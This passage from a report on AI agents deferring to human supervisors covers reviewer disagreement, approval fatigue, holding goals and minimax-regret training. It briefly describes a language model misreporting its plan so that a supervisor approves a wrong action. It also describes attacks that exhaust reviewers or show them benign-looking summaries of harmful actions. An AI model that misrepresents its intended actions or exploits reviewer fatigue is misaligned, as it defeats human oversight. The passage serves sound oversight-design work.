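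The study included only five experts, and nobody asked its supervisors to judge a goal. Still, it suggests that not every human is a good mentor. If a novice's answer is no better than the agent's own choice, asking for help takes up the novice's attention without preventing mistakes.

Supervisors can also disagree about what is safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions proposed by AI agents as risky or not, and agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ = 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor with one fixed policy, but there may be no single policy for the agent to learn if reviewers answer the same request differently or one reviewer changes their mind.

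### What the supervisor needs to see

People in the tunnel study judged the robot by watching it, but when a goal is flagged before the agent moves, the supervisor has no behavior to watch. The supervisor sees a command such as "go to the purple door", which may be sensible, and has to guess whether this agent would carry it out correctly.

A novelty score alone gives the human little help. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored a robot's reported confidence levels. A more useful display would show where the agent is about to go. If the screen marks the red door as the agent's destination, anyone who asked for the purple door can see the error.

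The destination marked for the supervisor must come from the policy that will move the agent, for instance by simulating its first steps. If a language model describes the plan instead, it might reword the command as "I will go to the purple door" while the policy heads for the red one. The supervisor would then approve the wrong action with more confidence than before.

The display should also give the reason for the flag and show whether the agent can undo its next action.

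*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar practices among software agents. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, has two kinds of human check. In the first, the user confirms a proposed action. In the second, the agent returns control so that a person can change the action's details or add context before it is carried out. Applied to goals, the second kind would let the supervisor replace "the bright door" with "the yellow door".

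It is also closer to the theory, because Plaut's mentor supplies the right action. A supervisor who can only approve or reject gives the agent much less information. A rejection rules out only one option, and the user still wants something done.

### How many requests a person can answer

A request for help interrupts the person who receives it, but it also frees them from constant watching. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, measured both effects with 20 people and a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's labels for the objects it detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts, and in another a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

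In the remaining session, a learned policy decided when to ask for help. The researchers trained it on simulated missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. The policy asked mostly when estimated progress alone was low, and in those cases it asked more often when estimated progress after help was high.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
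|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | None | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was measured with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which higher scores mean a heavier load. It was highest when the robot never asked for help, because people had to keep checking on it. Several said the alerts helped most when they were focused on the labelling task. The learned policy did significantly better than both alternatives on area and workload. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance, and people did not trust the robot more or find its alerts more useful.

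Multiplying the averages gives roughly nine unproductive alerts per session under the fixed rule and four under the learned policy. The learned policy had fewer mostly because it asked less often. More than a third of its alerts still did not lead to help and progress, which would rarely happen with YRC-Bench's simulated experts.

The learned policy's alerts and recoveries took about two minutes of each ten-minute session, so five such robots could fill one supervisor's time even if no two needed help at once. A check on goals may interrupt the supervisor less often, because it runs once per command.

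The timing of a question also affects how much it burdens the person answering. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes a controlled experiment by Bailey and colleagues, who interrupted people either during a computer task or at a natural break. Interruptions during the task significantly increased completion time, errors, discomfort and anxiety. A question about a command may be well timed if it goes straight back to the user who just gave it, but a separate supervisor may be in the middle of something else.

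Over longer periods, the greater danger is that people keep answering requests without thinking about them. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness of human checks on agents: as users get used to confirmation prompts, they begin to approve actions without examining them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds automation bias, in which reviewers trust a system's output so much that they lose their own understanding of the task. It warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before any failure.

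*Oversight Has a Capacity* finds that if each request tires the reviewer, a policy that asks more often can be less safe, an effect that a simple cost rule does not account for. The result comes from a model run on scored agent actions, and the paper did not test it on people.

The earlier cost example used an invented detector and 1,000 commands, 20 of them with bad goals. Suppose a reviewer who gets m requests stops each bad goal with probability 200/(200 + m).

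| Goals flagged | Bad goals among them | Chance of stopping each | Bad goals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 91% | 10.9 |
| 67 | 18 | 75% | 13.5 |
| 167 | 19 | 54% | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 17% | 3.3 |

Because the reviewer gets tired, asking about everything stops fewer bad goals than asking about only the 20 most suspicious. A tireless reviewer who was asked about everything would have stopped all 20 bad goals. The fatigue formula is invented, and a designer would have to measure how fatigue affects real reviewers, probably for each reviewer and each kind of task. The Spot study can't supply this measurement because its sessions lasted only ten minutes.

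*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests signs that a reviewer has probably stopped reviewing, such as no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper proposes rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Working without AI becomes more important as the agent improves. Plaut's algorithm, for example, is meant to ask its mentor for help less and less often, so the mentor gets less practice unless they keep doing the task themselves.

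The paper also recommends that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from an approval. This is awkward to follow when the goal comes from a user's command. The user who said "the bright door" knows best which door that was, but also wants the errand done and so has a reason to approve. A separate supervisor has no such incentive, but may not know what the user meant.

A hostile user or website could also exploit reviewer fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An attacker who sends 500 unusual but harmless goals raises m in the formula above, which makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next harmful one.

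### What the agent does while it waits

Plaut's mentor answers before the agent acts, and the simulated experts in YRC-Bench take over in the same step. With real people responding, the Spot robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to resume after an alert, including both the person's response and the robot's recovery. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 330 metres in 11 seconds.

An agent can usually check a goal before it starts, which makes it easier to hand a flagged goal to a human. A robot arm at rest can stay at rest while it waits, and it loses only time. Waiting is harder if the new command interrupts a task, for instance when the arm is holding a pan of hot oil or a car is in a fast lane.

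Flagging a goal does not determine what the agent should do instead. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, studied a simulated walking figure whose torso became three or five times heavier, which changed the physics but not the goal. Simple density models reliably recognized normal conditions, but several ways of using a shift signal, such as penalizing unusual plans or retraining the controller, either failed to improve the walking or made it worse in normal conditions. Zhao points out that distance from the training data does not indicate which part of the action to change, by how much or in which direction.

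Small add-on corrections, trained separately for each kind of shift, improved the walking and left normal performance intact. They would not help when the agent meets a new kind of shift. A walking figure also can't freeze mid-stride while it waits for advice.

While a goal-conditioned agent waits for a human, it can pursue a familiar holding goal, such as "put the object down" or "pull over". The designer can store a few of these goals, and the agent can choose whichever has a high estimated value and low disagreement from its current state. This works only if those estimates are still sound in the situation that triggered the request, so designers would need to test the holding goals in such situations.

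The agent can also avoid actions that it cannot undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns which actions these are from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the recordings, the agent infers that it cannot return from the second to the first. In the sword-and-shield grid, states without the sword always come before states with it, so a waiting agent would leave the sword alone. The method has no formal guarantee on the agent's performance.

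Designers also have to decide what the agent does when a supervisor doesn't answer. If it goes ahead, an overloaded supervisor approves every unanswered goal by default. The Singapore Consensus describes systems that resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. That is safer when waiting does no harm, but it leaves the agent stuck when the supervisor is asleep.

### Widening the training instead

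A designer can instead try to remove the errors before anyone uses the agent, with the minimax-regret training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A policy's regret on a level θ is

G(π; θ) = (best achievable score on θ) − (score of π on θ)

Suppose a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 levels. A policy that always runs to the corner scores 1 on those levels and 0 on the remaining one, so its average regret is 0.01, but its regret on the remaining level is 1. Minimax-regret training looks for high-regret levels like this one and trains the policy on them until the mouse heads for the cheese.

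The guarantee covers every mixture of levels from the same space. In their main setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on all of them and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level. Regret on a mixture is an average of regrets on single levels, so it is also at most ε, however common the unusual levels become in use. If the search for bad levels is imperfect, the bound loosens in proportion.

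When the policy cannot see everything about the level, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid. For example, nothing in the buildings described earlier shows whether the purple door usually opens, so no policy can avoid some regret when choosing whether to try it.

The guarantee needs a generator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reward functions may be wrong in these corner cases. If no level available before deployment is revealing, they point to other approaches, including Trinh and colleagues' work on asking an expert.

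| | Deferring to a supervisor | Minimax-regret training |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | A distance that places goals close together only if they call for similar actions | A generator that can produce the revealing levels and goals |
| Source of correct behaviour | A supervisor who answers well and in time | A reward that is correct in rare cases |
| Goal that nobody foresaw | The agent asks, if the distance is large | No guarantee |
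| Main cost | The supervisor's attention | Training and building the generator |

For the door agent, the designer could treat the command as part of the level. The generator would then have to produce purple commands, and the reward would have to recognize a purple door. This would correct an agent that walks to a red door instead, but the supervisor would never see the request.

Minimizing regret does not train an agent to refuse an impossible goal. On a grid without a purple door, every policy fails equally at "go to the purple door", so regret is zero whatever the agent does. Ignoring such levels is otherwise an advantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximize the worst-case score, without subtracting the best achievable score, can still allow goal misgeneralization when some levels have low scores for every policy. To teach refusal, the designer would have to reward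 it, so that an agent that acts on an impossible goal gets less than the best achievable score.

Designers can also combine the two methods. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that someone can train on a revealing level once it is identified, and a supervisor who corrects a flagged goal has identified one. Adding that level and its corrected goal to the training set could spare the next supervisor the same question. It would also train the agent on the supervisor's mistakes, so a designer should first check corrections from people like the confident novices in the tunnel study.
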